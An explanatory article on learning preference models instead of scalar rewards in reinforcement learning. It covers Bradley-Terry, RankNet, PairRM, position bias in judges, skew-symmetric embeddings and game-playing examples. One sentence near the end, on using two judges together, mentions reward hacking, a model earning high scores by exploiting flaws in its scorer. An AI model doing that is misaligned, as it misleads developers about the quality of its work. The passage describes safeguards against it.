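# Preference models and scalar reward: learning to order state-action pairs directly

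## What is the difference between scoring and comparing state-action pairs?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions) learns how to behave by acting and getting feedback. In the standard setting, the feedback is a number called the reward, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. In preference-based reinforcement learning, somebody instead compares two things the agent did, or might do, and picks the better one. The usual reason, given in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), is that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Developers train language models on human comparisons of this kind.

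The common practice is to turn the comparisons back into a score and then proceed as before. Another option is to keep the comparison and train a model that takes two state-action pairs and outputs which is better. Whether this is a different method or the same one in other notation depends on how a few terms are defined.

### A delivery robot

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces the basic terms using a can-collecting robot that must monitor its battery. This section uses an office delivery robot instead, with simpler numbers.

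At each time step the robot is in a *state*, which here is only its battery charge, full or low. It then takes an *action*: deliver a parcel, wait, or recharge. It can recharge only when the battery is low, since recharging a full battery is pointless. This leaves five *state-action pairs*, written (s,a): (full, deliver), (full, wait), (low, deliver), (low, wait) and (low, recharge).

The robot receives a *reward* after each action. A completed delivery earns 3. With a full battery, the delivery always succeeds and leaves the battery low. With a low battery, it succeeds half the time; otherwise the robot stalls, somebody has to carry it back, and the reward is −2. The battery stays low in both cases. Waiting earns 0 and changes nothing, while recharging earns 0 and fills the battery. Since an action can have several outcomes, r(s,a) is the expected reward, so r(low, deliver) = ½ × 3 + ½ ×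 (−2) = 0.5.

The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from state to state make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The textbook treats this as a requirement on the state, which has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If the robot's motor overheated after three deliveries in a row, the state would have to include more than battery charge.

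A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the robot's policy is to deliver when full and recharge when low. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each further step of delay. Here γ is ½, a harsh discount that keeps the arithmetic short. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. For the robot, V(full) = 3 + ½V(low) and V(low) = 0 + ½V(full), so V(full) = 4 and V(low) = 2.

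The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Delivering on a low battery has Q = 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, and recharging has Q = 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), so delivering on a low battery has an advantage of −0.5. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time the robot spends on each state-action pair when following that policy. Here the robot alternates between (full, deliver) and (low, recharge), so it spends half its time on each.

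### Two kinds of function

A reward function takes one state-action pair and returns a number. A comparison model takes two. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, define it in two versions. Writing z for a pair (s,a) and z' for another pair (s',a'), a *pairwise-preference function* P(z,z') returns a number between 0 and 1, with P(z,z') = 1 − P(z',z). A *preference margin* M(z,z') returns any real number, with

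M(z,z') = −M(z',z).

A positive margin means a preference for z, a negative one means a preference for z', and zero means indifference. The margin's size is the amount of utility one would give up to get z rather than z'.

The equation above is called *antisymmetry*. Swapping the inputs exactly reverses the preference, so M(z,z) = 0. The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) put each voter's judgements into a matrix with this property, which they call "skew-symmetric", and read each entry as a "degree of preference". They note that different disciplines have used score differences, score ratios or just orderings as the entries.

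*Transitivity* means that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Antisymmetry does not imply transitivity, because an antisymmetric margin can contain a *cycle*, in which a is preferred to b, b to c and c to a.

The two kinds of function also differ in size. The robot's reward function is a list of five numbers. Its margin is a five-by-five table, in which antisymmetry leaves ten entries free. Four of the ten compare actions in the same state (one in the full state, three in the low state), and the other six compare pairs from different states. Many comparison models cover only the same-state entries. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) write such a model as C(a ≻ a' | s), the predicted preference for action a over action a' in state s.

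Scoring needs only five numbers where comparing needs ten, but those five can be hard to obtain. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, gives an example from earlier work on planning medical treatment. The designers had assigned a patient's death a reward of −60, but nothing about the problem determines that number. The paper also gives a milder example from robot soccer, where a corner kick is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much.

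### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose somebody judges that, on a low battery, recharging is better than delivering. They might mean that it has the better immediate outcome, that it has the better long-run value, or that a whole run containing it went better. To see that these come apart, take three logged runs of three steps each, all starting on a low battery:

- The robot tries to deliver and stalls, then recharges, then delivers (rewards −2, 0, 3).
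- The robot waits, then recharges, then delivers (0, 0, 3).
- The robot recharges, then waits twice (0, 0, 0).

| Action on a low battery | Immediate reward r | Long-run value Q | Discounted return of the logged run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.25 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Recharge | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A different action comes first in each column. Delivering has the best immediate outcome, and recharging has the best long-run value. The best run began with waiting, even though waiting has the lowest long-run value of the three. A labeller could therefore correctly choose any of the three actions as best, so comparisons are hard to interpret unless we know which criterion the labellers used.

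Which meaning is most useful depends on whether the labeller or the agent has to work out the long-run consequences of actions. Wirth and colleagues report earlier findings that feedback about immediate reward is difficult to use, because a short-term preference only compares actions within one state and doesn't show how to weigh a gain in one state against a loss in another. Long-run preferences avoid this problem. If the labeller judges actions by their best achievable consequences, the agent only has to pick the preferred action in every state, but the labeller has to know those consequences, which is hard.

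Whole trajectories are the easiest to judge because the outcome is visible, but the agent must then work out which steps deserve credit for it. This is the *credit assignment problem*. In the winning run above, the recharge and the delivery deserved credit, but the wait didn't. Trajectories that start in different states are even harder to learn from, because one may have won by starting in a better state. As of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between such trajectories.

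Comparisons across states are also ambiguous because they can be about the quality of the decisions or about the prospects that follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that chess annotators mark moves and positions with separate symbols, and that the two need not agree. An excellent move may be the only escape from immediate defeat and still leave a poor position. In the robot example, waiting with a full battery is a mistake (its advantage is −2) and recharging a low one is the right choice (its advantage is 0), yet both have an action value of 2. Someone who compares the quality of the decisions will prefer the recharge, while someone who compares the prospects will be indifferent.

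### Order, probability and margin

Comparison models also differ in how much they output. At minimum, a model outputs an order, such as z over z'. An order alone can be enough for choosing among the actions available in one state because, as Fürnkranz and colleagues point out, an agent does not need precise utilities to take the best action. An order also ranks the runners-up, which a policy that names one best action does not. Fürnkranz and colleagues allow the order to leave some pairs incomparable. If one treatment is better for the tumour and another is easier on the patient, there may be no fact about which is better overall.

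A probability of preference adds information about how reliably z wins. Pukdee and colleagues define it, without assuming that any score exists, as z's share of wins among all comparisons of the same two items in the same context. If z won 60 of 80, the probability is 0.75. It does not measure how strongly people prefer z. If ten people all slightly prefer z, the probability is 1, but it is only 0.6 if six of the ten prefer z, even when people on both sides feel strongly.

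The margin between two scores measures how strongly one action is preferred to the other, in units you can add and average. When the robot's battery is low, its actions rank by long-run value as recharge, deliver, wait. Recharging beats delivering by 0.5, and delivering beats waiting by 0.5, so recharging beats waiting by 1. An agent that has only the order cannot tell this from a case where recharging wins by 100. The size of the margin doesn't matter if the agent just takes the top action, but it does if the agent has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

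The *Bradley-Terry model* is the usual bridge between scores and comparisons, and Pukdee and colleagues describe it as the predominant approach. It assumes that every item has a hidden score r and that

P(z,z') = σ(r(z) − r(z')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of ½, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula can also be inverted to recover score differences from observed win rates. This is how developers usually derive a reward model from human comparisons, in practice by maximising the likelihood of the data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle, because numerical scores always put the options in order.

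The r in this formula is a score for whatever the labellers compared, so it isn't necessarily a reward. If they judged long-run value, the fitted score will resemble Q, and an agent that sums it over time will count the same future rewards many times.

### From a reward to a margin and back

Every reward function gives a margin by subtraction:

M(z,z') = r(z) − r(z').

For the robot, M((low, recharge), (low, deliver)) = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Replacing r with Q gives 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 for the same two pairs, so the preference switches from delivering to recharging.

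The reverse direction does not always work. Any margin that comes from subtraction must satisfy

M(z,z'') = M(z,z') + M(z',z''),

because the r(z') terms cancel on the right. Colaço Carr and colleagues use this to show that some margins match no reward function. The condition is also sufficient. Pick any pair z₀ as a reference point and define r(z) = M(z,z₀). Then r(z) − r(z') = M(z,z₀) + M(z₀,z') = M(z,z'), as it should. A preference that meets the condition is *additive*.

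Jiang and colleagues liken a score to a potential, such as height on a map, and comparisons to a flow between points. The climb from a to c equals the climb from a to b plus the climb from b to c, and the climbs on any round trip sum to zero. Differences between scores add up in the same way, which is a stronger condition than transitivity. If a beats b by 1, b beats c by 1 and a beats c by 1, the preferences are transitive, but for the margins to be additive, a would have to beat c by 2. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the order of the three items, but no scores reproduce all three margins.

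Comparisons fix a score only up to a constant, because the reference point was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any of the margins. Additivity therefore reduces the robot's ten free numbers to four. The missing constant is harmless if a task goes on forever, but it matters a good deal if the task can end early, because a bonus of 10 per step rewards prolonging the task.

Colaço Carr and colleagues correctly note that P(z,z') − ½ is always a valid margin, but if P comes from a Bradley-Terry model, this margin is not the reward difference, and the best policy under it can differ from the one with the highest average reward. Suppose one policy spends all its time on a state-action pair with reward 1, while another spends a fifth of its time on a pair with reward 10 and the rest on a pair with reward 0. The uneven policy has twice the average reward. But if we draw a random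 pair from each policy and compare them under Bradley-Terry, the uneven policy wins only about 42% of the time, because σ flattens out and a lead of 9 counts for little more than a lead of 4. The paper's remedy is to fit σ(M(z,z')) to the data, so that under ideal conditions M equals r(z) − r(z').

A comparison model can therefore do everything a reward function can, and more. Using one in place of a reward function requires knowing how to learn the model from data, how an agent should act given only comparisons, and which preferences and goals the model can express that a reward function can't.

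## How is a network built to output an order?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples. A network that compares two state-action pairs has to combine them at some point. One design runs each pair through a separate copy of the network and subtracts the outputs, while another takes both pairs together as input. A more recent design turns each pair into a vector and combines the vectors with a special product. The choice determines whether the output is antisymmetric, whether it can contain cycles, and how much computation a ranking takes.

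Most of these designs come from web search, where the items are documents, and from language model training, where the items are responses to a prompt. In language model training, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. For the delivery robot, the input would encode the battery charge and the action.

### Subtracting two scores

In 2005, Burges, Shaked and colleagues introduced RankNet, a network for ordering search results, in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. It runs each item separately through the same scoring network g and subtracts:

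M(z,z') = g(z) − g(z'), and P(z,z') = σ(M(z,z')).

A network supplies the scores in a Bradley-Terry model. In training, each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(g(winner) − g(loser)), where g is the network's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Only training requires pairs; the trained network scores one item at a time.

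Because the output is a difference of two scores, it is antisymmetric and transitive whatever the weights are.

Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, proved the same for a larger family of networks, which they call DirectRanker. Here each copy outputs a list of features f(z) instead of one number. The network subtracts one list from the other and feeds the result to a single output neuron, which takes a weighted sum with weights w and applies a function τ. If the neuron adds no constant, and τ keeps the sign of its input and satisfies τ(−t) = −τ(t), then

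τ(w·(f(z) − f(z'))) = τ(g(z) − g(z')), where g(z) = w·f(z).

The features collapse into one score g. DirectRanker therefore looks like a network for pairs, but it can't represent a cycle.

The proof depends on the weighted sum. Suppose the last stage instead counted the features on which each item scores higher, and take three items with features (3,1,2), (2,3,1) and (1,2,3). The first item beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two features out of three. This network would still subtract features and be antisymmetric, but its output would contain a cycle.

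Both guarantees simplify training. Antisymmetry lets developers always feed the better item into the first copy, and transitivity means they don't have to compare excellent items with terrible ones directly, as long as they compare each grade with the next. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) also notes that, unlike a network trained to hit target scores, DirectRanker isn't penalized for learning a stretched or squeezed version of the scores if the order is right.

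With enough capacity, the design can learn any complete transitive order of a finite set. Köppel and colleagues show this by constructing suitable scores. The first item gets 0, and each further item goes 1 above the current top score, 1 below the current bottom score, or halfway between its neighbours' scores. The sizes of the gaps between scores are therefore arbitrary. The design also cannot leave two items incomparable. In the journal version, Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2025) note that RankNet always extends a partial order to a complete one. RankNet would therefore rank even the two cancer treatments that Fürnkranz and colleagues leave incomparable.

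### Feeding in both items together

A joint classifier takes both items as a single input. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built a widely used example, PairRanker (also known as PairRM), in *LLM-Blender* to pick the best of eleven language models' responses to the same prompt. They argue that such responses often differ only slightly, and that even people find it hard to judge one without seeing another.

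PairRM is a Transformer, a type of network in which each word's representation can depend on the other words. Its input is one sequence containing the prompt, the first response and the second response, with a marker before each. A small network on top converts the markers' representations into a score for each response, and the margin is the difference between the two scores.

A network that scores two responses together resembles RankNet, but each score depends on both responses. The same response might score 2 against one alternative and 0.5 against another, so the score differences need not add up across pairs, and the network can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

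Other joint classifiers use a language model's ability to answer questions. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether one response is better than the other and use the probability of "yes" as the preference.

With enough capacity, a joint classifier can fit any table of comparisons, including contradictory ones. The robot's five state-action pairs give 20 ordered comparisons between different pairs. Antisymmetry leaves only ten of these free, since the result of comparing A with B determines the result of comparing B with A. But the classifier's 20 outputs can vary independently, so it can rank A above B in one comparison and B above A in the other.

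### Position bias and its repairs

A Transformer marks each word with its position. In many language models, a word's representation can also draw only on earlier words, so only the second response's representation can draw on the other response. Swapping the responses therefore changes the computation and can change the verdict, a fault known as *position bias*.

Suppose a classifier gives z an 80% chance of beating z' when z is listed first, and gives z' a 60% chance when z' is listed first. An agent that always lists the new option first would switch between z and z' forever.

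The size of the bias varies widely between models. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could pick the correct mathematical proof from a pair. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proving theorems, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so it mostly picked whichever proof came first. GPT-4o leaned towards the second.

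Judges trained specifically to compare things can also be affected by the order in which they see them. *AesRM* (2026) found that UniRM, which judges videos, changed its verdict after a swap on 29.9% of pairs in one test set and 10.4% in another. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order lowered the score of the judge RRM-7B on an instruction-following test from 75.8 to 29.6.

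A judge that picks the first response half the time on average may still have a position bias. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that at first favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning, its rate of choosing the first response moved to about 50%, but the rate kept fluctuating between batches until the developers added a separate correction. A judge could also average 50% while ignoring the content of the responses.

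If developers shuffle each training pair, position no longer predicts the right answer. Jiang, Ren and Lin do this for PairRM, and Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, do it for a judge of Meta's chat characters. Xu and colleagues go further and put both orders of every pair into the same training batch. Shuffling adds almost no work, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe the outputs of such classifiers as still highly asymmetric.

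**Querying both orders.** The user can run the classifier twice and average:

P̄(z,z') = ½[P(z,z') + 1 − P(z',z)].

In the example above, this gives ½(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6 for z and 0.4 for z'. The result is exactly antisymmetric, and any item gets 0.5 against itself, but each comparison now takes two passes through the network. Averaging also can't add information the classifier lacks. If the classifier always picks the first item, the average is 0.5 for every pair, which is consistent but gives no ordering.

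**A swap-consistency penalty.** Developers can also punish inconsistency during training. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026), a report on a language model with 3 billion parameters, describes a pairwise reward model trained with an extra loss, the average over pairs of

(M(z,z') + M(z',z))².

The penalty is zero exactly when the two margins are negatives of each other. The Nanbeige team took the idea from Xu and colleagues, who compare probabilities instead of margins. Their penalty for the example would be (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. They multiply it by only 0.1 to keep some difference between the positions.

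A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every pair incurs no penalty, so the penalty is useful only alongside the ordinary loss. *R³-SQL* (2026), which ranks database queries written by a language model, avoids this problem by using a bonus instead. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1, plus another 0.5 if it remains correct after the inputs are swapped, so consistent indecision receives no reward.

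None of these training methods guarantees consistency on new inputs. Xu and colleagues included both orders in every batch and also applied the penalty. On prompts like those in training, their model was almost equally accurate in the two orders (68.3% and 68.4%), and averaging raised accuracy to 69.5%. On unfamiliar prompts, accuracy was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other, and averaging did no better than the stronger order.

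### Making a joint network antisymmetric

A more reliable approach is to build the symmetry into the network. Given any joint network f, define

M(z,z') = f(z,z') − f(z',z).

The margin f(a, b) − f(b, a) changes sign when the inputs are swapped. Any antisymmetric margin M can be written this way by setting f = M/2. The method resembles averaging over both input orders after training, but here the subtraction is part of the model during training.

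*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to judge images of vehicles in computer-generated driving videos. A large image network first turns each image into a vector. A much smaller network h then takes the two vectors in both orders and outputs s₁₂ and s₂₁, and the preference probability is σ((s₁₂ − s₂₁)/2). Because the large network handles each image separately, it has to run only once per image, and only the small network has to run for every pair.

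SortNet, by Rigutini, Papini and colleagues (2011), gets antisymmetry by sharing weights. The network has a hidden layer and two outputs, one for "z is better" and one for "z' is better". Every hidden neuron has a twin with the weights for the two items exchanged. If one neuron computes a function of 2z − z', its twin computes the same function of 2z' − z. The twins' connections to the two outputs are also exchanged. Swapping the inputs therefore swaps the twins' values and the two outputs. Subtracting the second output from the first gives an antisymmetric margin.

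Rigutini and colleagues prove that a network with this restriction can still approximate any antisymmetric comparison function that an ordinary network of the same depth could. They take an ordinary network that approximates half the desired function and add a mirrored copy that supplies the other half, which doubles the number of hidden neurons.

Neither construction guarantees transitivity. SortNet can learn cycles because it compares items before reducing them to scores, whereas DirectRanker scores each item first. But Rigutini and colleagues found that SortNet easily learned transitivity when the training data supported it.

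### Embeddings with a skew-symmetric product

Zhang and colleagues wanted to process each item only once, as RankNet does, but still allow cycles. Their General Preference Model runs each response through a language model and outputs a vector v, called an *embedding*, instead of a score. The margin between items i and j is

M(i,j) = vᵢᵀ R vⱼ,

where R is a fixed *skew-symmetric* matrix, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. This makes the margin antisymmetric. In the smallest version, an embedding has two numbers, v = (a,b), and R has the rows (0,1) and (−1,0), which gives

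M(i,j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

(The sign of R varies between the paper's formulas. Here a positive margin means that i is preferred.) Longer embeddings consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds their contributions.

If every embedding has the form (r,c), with the same positive constant c, the margin becomes c(rᵢ − rⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with the scores multiplied by c. For example, on a low battery, the rewards for delivering and recharging are 0.5 and 0. With c = 1, the embeddings (0.5,1) and (0,1) give a margin of 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 0.5, which equals the difference between the rewards.

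To get a cycle, both numbers have to vary. For vectors of length 1, the margin is the sine of the angle from i anticlockwise to j, so an item beats whatever lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Place rock at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240:

- rock = (1, 0)
- scissors = (−0.5, 0.866)
- paper = (−0.5, −0.866)

The margin of rock over scissors is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. Scissors over paper and paper over rock have the same margin, and the reverse comparisons give −0.866. Since σ(0.866) is about 0.70, each item wins about 70% of the time against the item it beats. Bradley-Terry embeddings can't represent this cycle because they all lie on a line to one side of the origin, and the embeddings of a cycle's members have to surround the origin.

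Favourites can win more than 70% of the time in the full model, which keeps embeddings at length 1 but multiplies their products by scales that it computes from the prompt. A temperature setting then rescales the result. If the combined factor were 5, the margins would be ±4.33 and each favourite would win about 99% of the time. Because the scales depend on the prompt, the model as built compares responses to the same prompt, which correspond to actions in the same state.

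Zhang and colleagues prove, by constructing the embeddings, that 2k numbers per item are always enough to reproduce any antisymmetric table of margins among k items. In the sign convention used here, the first half of item i's embedding, aᵢ, lists half of its margin M(i,j) against each item j. The second half, bᵢ, has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The model computes the margin as aᵢ·bⱼ − bᵢ·aⱼ. The first product equals ½M(i,j) and the second equals ½M(j,i), which is −½M(i,j), so the difference is M(i,j).

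A second theorem shows that k numbers are enough when k is even. Rock-paper-scissors needs just two, far below the general bound of six.

These theorems are about a fixed list of items, and the first proof stores the whole preference table in the embeddings. A trained network has to embed items it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings of only two to eight numbers, but an arbitrary table for a thousand items can require a thousand numbers per item. Their models can therefore represent only some of the possible preferences among that many items, though they did learn short artificial cycles perfectly.

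### The cost of ranking many items

RankNet and the General Preference Model need K passes through the network for K items. The General Preference Model also multiplies the embeddings for each pair, but this takes very little computation. A joint classifier needs a pass for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs, or K(K−1) passes if it evaluates each pair in both orders. For 100 items, computing scores or embeddings takes 100 passes, while the classifier needs 4,950 or 9,900. Each classifier pass also has a longer input, because it contains two items.

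ReinDriveGen falls in between. It compares 16 candidate videos at a time, which requires 16 passes through the large network and 240 through the small one for each vehicle in each frame.

*H2CE* (2026), a system for ranking places in local search, reduces computation by scoring each candidate individually and then comparing only the top K with one another, in both orders. With 1,000 places and a shortlist of ten, this would take 1,000 + 90 passes, instead of the 999,000 needed to compare every pair in both orders. However, if the first stage leaves out a good candidate, the comparisons can't add it back.

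A good sorting algorithm can order K items without comparing every pair. It needs at most about K log₂ K comparisons, or roughly 660 for 100 items. Finding only the best item takes K−1 comparisons. Jiang, Ren and Lin offer this as an option for PairRM, which compares the best response so far with each remaining one in turn and keeps the winner. If each pair is run in both orders, eleven responses take 20 passes, compared with 110 for comparing every pair.

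These shortcuts rely on transitivity. When a beats b and b beats c, a sorting algorithm places a above c without comparing them. If the preferences cycle, the result can depend on the starting order. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if rock faces paper and the winner faces scissors, scissors wins. In this game, whichever item enters last always wins. Comparing every pair would show that each item has one win and one loss.

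Cycles among lower-ranked items do less harm, because an item that beats all the others will still win the champion's run from any starting order. Cycles may also do little damage in practice. Rigutini and colleagues sorted the same items from different starting orders and with different algorithms. Most results were identical, and the rest differed by one to five positions in a thousand. Jiang, Ren and Lin still got their best results by adding up the margins over all pairs, and made that PairRM's default.

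Another shortcut is to compare every item with one fixed reference, which takes K comparisons. Xu and colleagues do this when they train a language model, using a response sampled in advance as the reference. This again gives each item a single score, like the definition r(z) = M(z,z₀) in the previous section, and it has the same limitation. With rock as the reference, paper scores 0.70, rock 0.50 and scissors 0.30, so scissors ranks below paper even though scissors beats paper.

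Developers can also use both kinds of model. Nie and colleagues trained a scoring network and a joint classifier on human preferences between chat responses. They used the scoring network for reinforcement learning, and both models to calculate win rates when evaluating new versions. They say adding the classifier helps guard against *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

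The table compares the designs, counting the passes needed to compare all K items with one another.

| Design | Antisymmetric | Transitive | What it can express | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of two scores (RankNet, DirectRanker) | Always | Always | Any complete transitive order of a finite set, but no cycles | K passes |
| Joint classifier (PairRM) | Only if the user averages both orders; training repairs are approximate | Not guaranteed | Any table of comparisons, including contradictory ones | K(K−1)/2 passes, or K(K−1) for both orders |
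| Joint network with built-in antisymmetry (SortNet, ReinDriveGen) | Always | Not guaranteed | Any antisymmetric margin, including cycles | SortNet: K(K−1)/2 passes. ReinDriveGen: K large passes and K(K−1) small ones |
| Embeddings with a skew-symmetric product (General Preference Model) | Always | Not guaranteed | Any antisymmetric margin among k items if embeddings have 2k numbers; fewer possibilities with short embeddings | K passes, plus a cheap product per pair |

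## When is the order of actions enough to act well?

A *greedy* agent, which always takes the action it estimates to be best, uses only the order of the actions available in its current state. If the delivery robot's long-run values on a low battery were 100, 7 and −3 instead of 2, 1.5 and 1, it would still recharge. We can apply a different strictly increasing function to the values in each state without changing what the robot does. For example, we can subtract V(s) to get the advantages.

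If preferences are transitive, infinitely many value functions give the right order. Utgoff and Clouse concluded in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning* (1991) that finding any one of them should therefore be easier than finding the one with the exact values.

The actions do have to be ordered by long-run value. If the agent ranks them by their value under the best possible policy, acting greedily is optimal. If it ranks them by their value under its current policy, acting greedily gives a policy at least as good as the current one. This standard result is called *policy improvement*.

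### Learning from an expert's choices

The idea of learning an order from choices goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1960s. As Utgoff and Clouse describe it, Samuel counted how often the value of each feature of a position was higher after the expert's move than after a rejected move, and how often it was lower. The feature's weight was the first count minus the second, divided by their sum. A feature that was higher 70 times and lower 30 times would get a weight of 0.4.

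In 1987, Utgoff and Saxena had a program learn a *preference predicate*, a rule P(x,y) that is true when state x is preferable to state y. Huberman had written such rules by hand for chess endgames in 1968. According to *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999), the program built its predicates from a known solution. A solution is a useful source of preferences because each step leads to one state instead of the alternatives.

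*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1988) applied the idea to backgammon. An earlier network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves, which are slow to produce because a position has about 20 legal moves and most are bad. The new network learned from a record of which move the expert played. Each recorded move gives a comparison with every other legal move in that position.

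The data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. The network had two mirrored halves and subtracted one half's score from the other's, as RankNet would more than fifteen years later. On the largest and hardest category of test positions, it agreed with Tesauro's choice 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the earlier design. It used about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It also won 64% of its games against the commercial program Gammontool, up from 59%. Against Tesauro it won 42%, up from an estimated 35%, but the older figure comes from only 100 games, so the gain could be due to chance.

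Tesauro also found that the worst blunders became rarer and easier to understand. But the old network needed hand-designed descriptions of each move, while the new one took only the resulting board, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from comparing.

Utgoff and Clouse put the method in a simple mathematical form. They describe a state x by a list of features F(x) and score it as H(x) = w·F(x), where w is a list of weights. If the expert prefers state C to state B, the weights have to satisfy

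w·(F(C) − F(B)) > 0.

Each choice gives one such inequality for each rejected alternative. When the weights violate an inequality, the program shifts them along the difference between the two feature lists.

They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. One program learned from preferences, with a brute-force search as the expert. Another used *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the estimate for a state towards the cost of the next step plus the estimate for the state after it. Its estimates should eventually equal the number of moves left. A third program combined the two methods and used the expert only when its last temporal-difference error was large.

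| | 3 disks | 4 disks | 5 disks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal differences: weight adjustments | 1,308 | 10,301 | Failed to learn the optimal solution |
| Preferences: weight adjustments | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Preferences: questions to the expert | 7 | 30 | 31 |
| Combined: weight adjustments | 35 | 131 | 409 |
| Combined: questions to the expert | 6 | 14 | 24 |

The comparison was uneven, as Utgoff and Clouse acknowledge, because the preference learner could ask an expert who knew the best move. But even without that disadvantage, the temporal-difference program could not have learned its target, the true number of moves left, because no weighted sum of the puzzle's features equals it. No weighted sum gets every preference right either, but the preference learner got enough right to solve the puzzle optimally.

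A later experiment on the board game Othello gives a fairer comparison. In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) trained the same kind of linear scoring function in several ways on the same 1,000 games between people. They trained the preference learner to score the board after the chosen move at least 1 point higher than the board after each rejected move, and a temporal-difference learner to predict who would win.

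With 6,561 features, the preference learner predicted about 53% of the moves in another 1,000 games, far more than the temporal-difference learner. This test favours a method trained to imitate moves, so the playing results are more informative. Looking only one move ahead, the preference learner won its matches against all 16 opponents, including strong players from other research groups. With only 192 simple features, a Bradley-Terry model of move choice predicted moves slightly better.

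With the simple features, the temporal-difference learner learned that corners are valuable, but not that playing next to an empty corner is dangerous. Runarsson and Lucas suggest that by late in the game, the discs next to a corner have often flipped to the colour of whoever holds it, so playing there no longer looks like a mistake. The preference learner learned both because it compared the moves available at the time.

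A program can also play well without imitating experts. One of the strongest players in the tournament learned from self-play using temporal differences, and an evolutionary algorithm selected its features. It often disagreed with the human experts.

### Comparing chess positions

In *DeepChess*, David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016) trained a network to pick the better of two chess positions for White. They had no expert labels for individual positions, only the results of 640,000 computer games. They discarded the draws, took ten positions from each remaining game, and paired random positions from games White won with random positions from games White lost. In each pair, they labelled the position from the won game as better. Any single label could be wrong, because White may have been losing at that point in a game it went on to win, but positions from won games are better on average.

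DeepChess used two copies of one network to turn the two positions into features, and further layers to compare the features. It is therefore a joint network, and its preferences are not guaranteed to be antisymmetric or transitive. It picked the position from the won game in 98.0% of test pairs. The two positions came from unrelated games, so that figure is little evidence of how well it chooses between similar moves. David and colleagues also describe setting aside individual positions for testing, not whole games, so the network may have trained on other positions from the same games.

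The matches are better evidence. Chess programs usually look ahead with *alpha-beta search*, which keeps two scores, one for the best outcome the player to move can already force and one for the best the opponent can. David and colleagues stored two positions instead. If a new position is better for the player than their stored position, it replaces it. If it is also better for the player than the opponent's stored position, the opponent would avoid it, so the program abandons that line. The search works without numerical scores, but it relies on the comparisons being transitive.

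The network replaced the hand-tuned scoring function in Falcon, a grandmaster-level program. The modified program beat another strong program, Crafty, 59 to 41, and roughly matched the original Falcon, 51.5 to 48.5, even though the network took four times as long to evaluate a position. With four times as much thinking time, it beat Falcon 63.5 to 36.5.

### How more accurate values can give a worse policy

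The results so far show that an order can be enough to act well. Weaver and Baxter showed that training for accurate values can make the order worse. Suppose states A and B have true values of 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5 but correctly put A first. Estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 but put B first.

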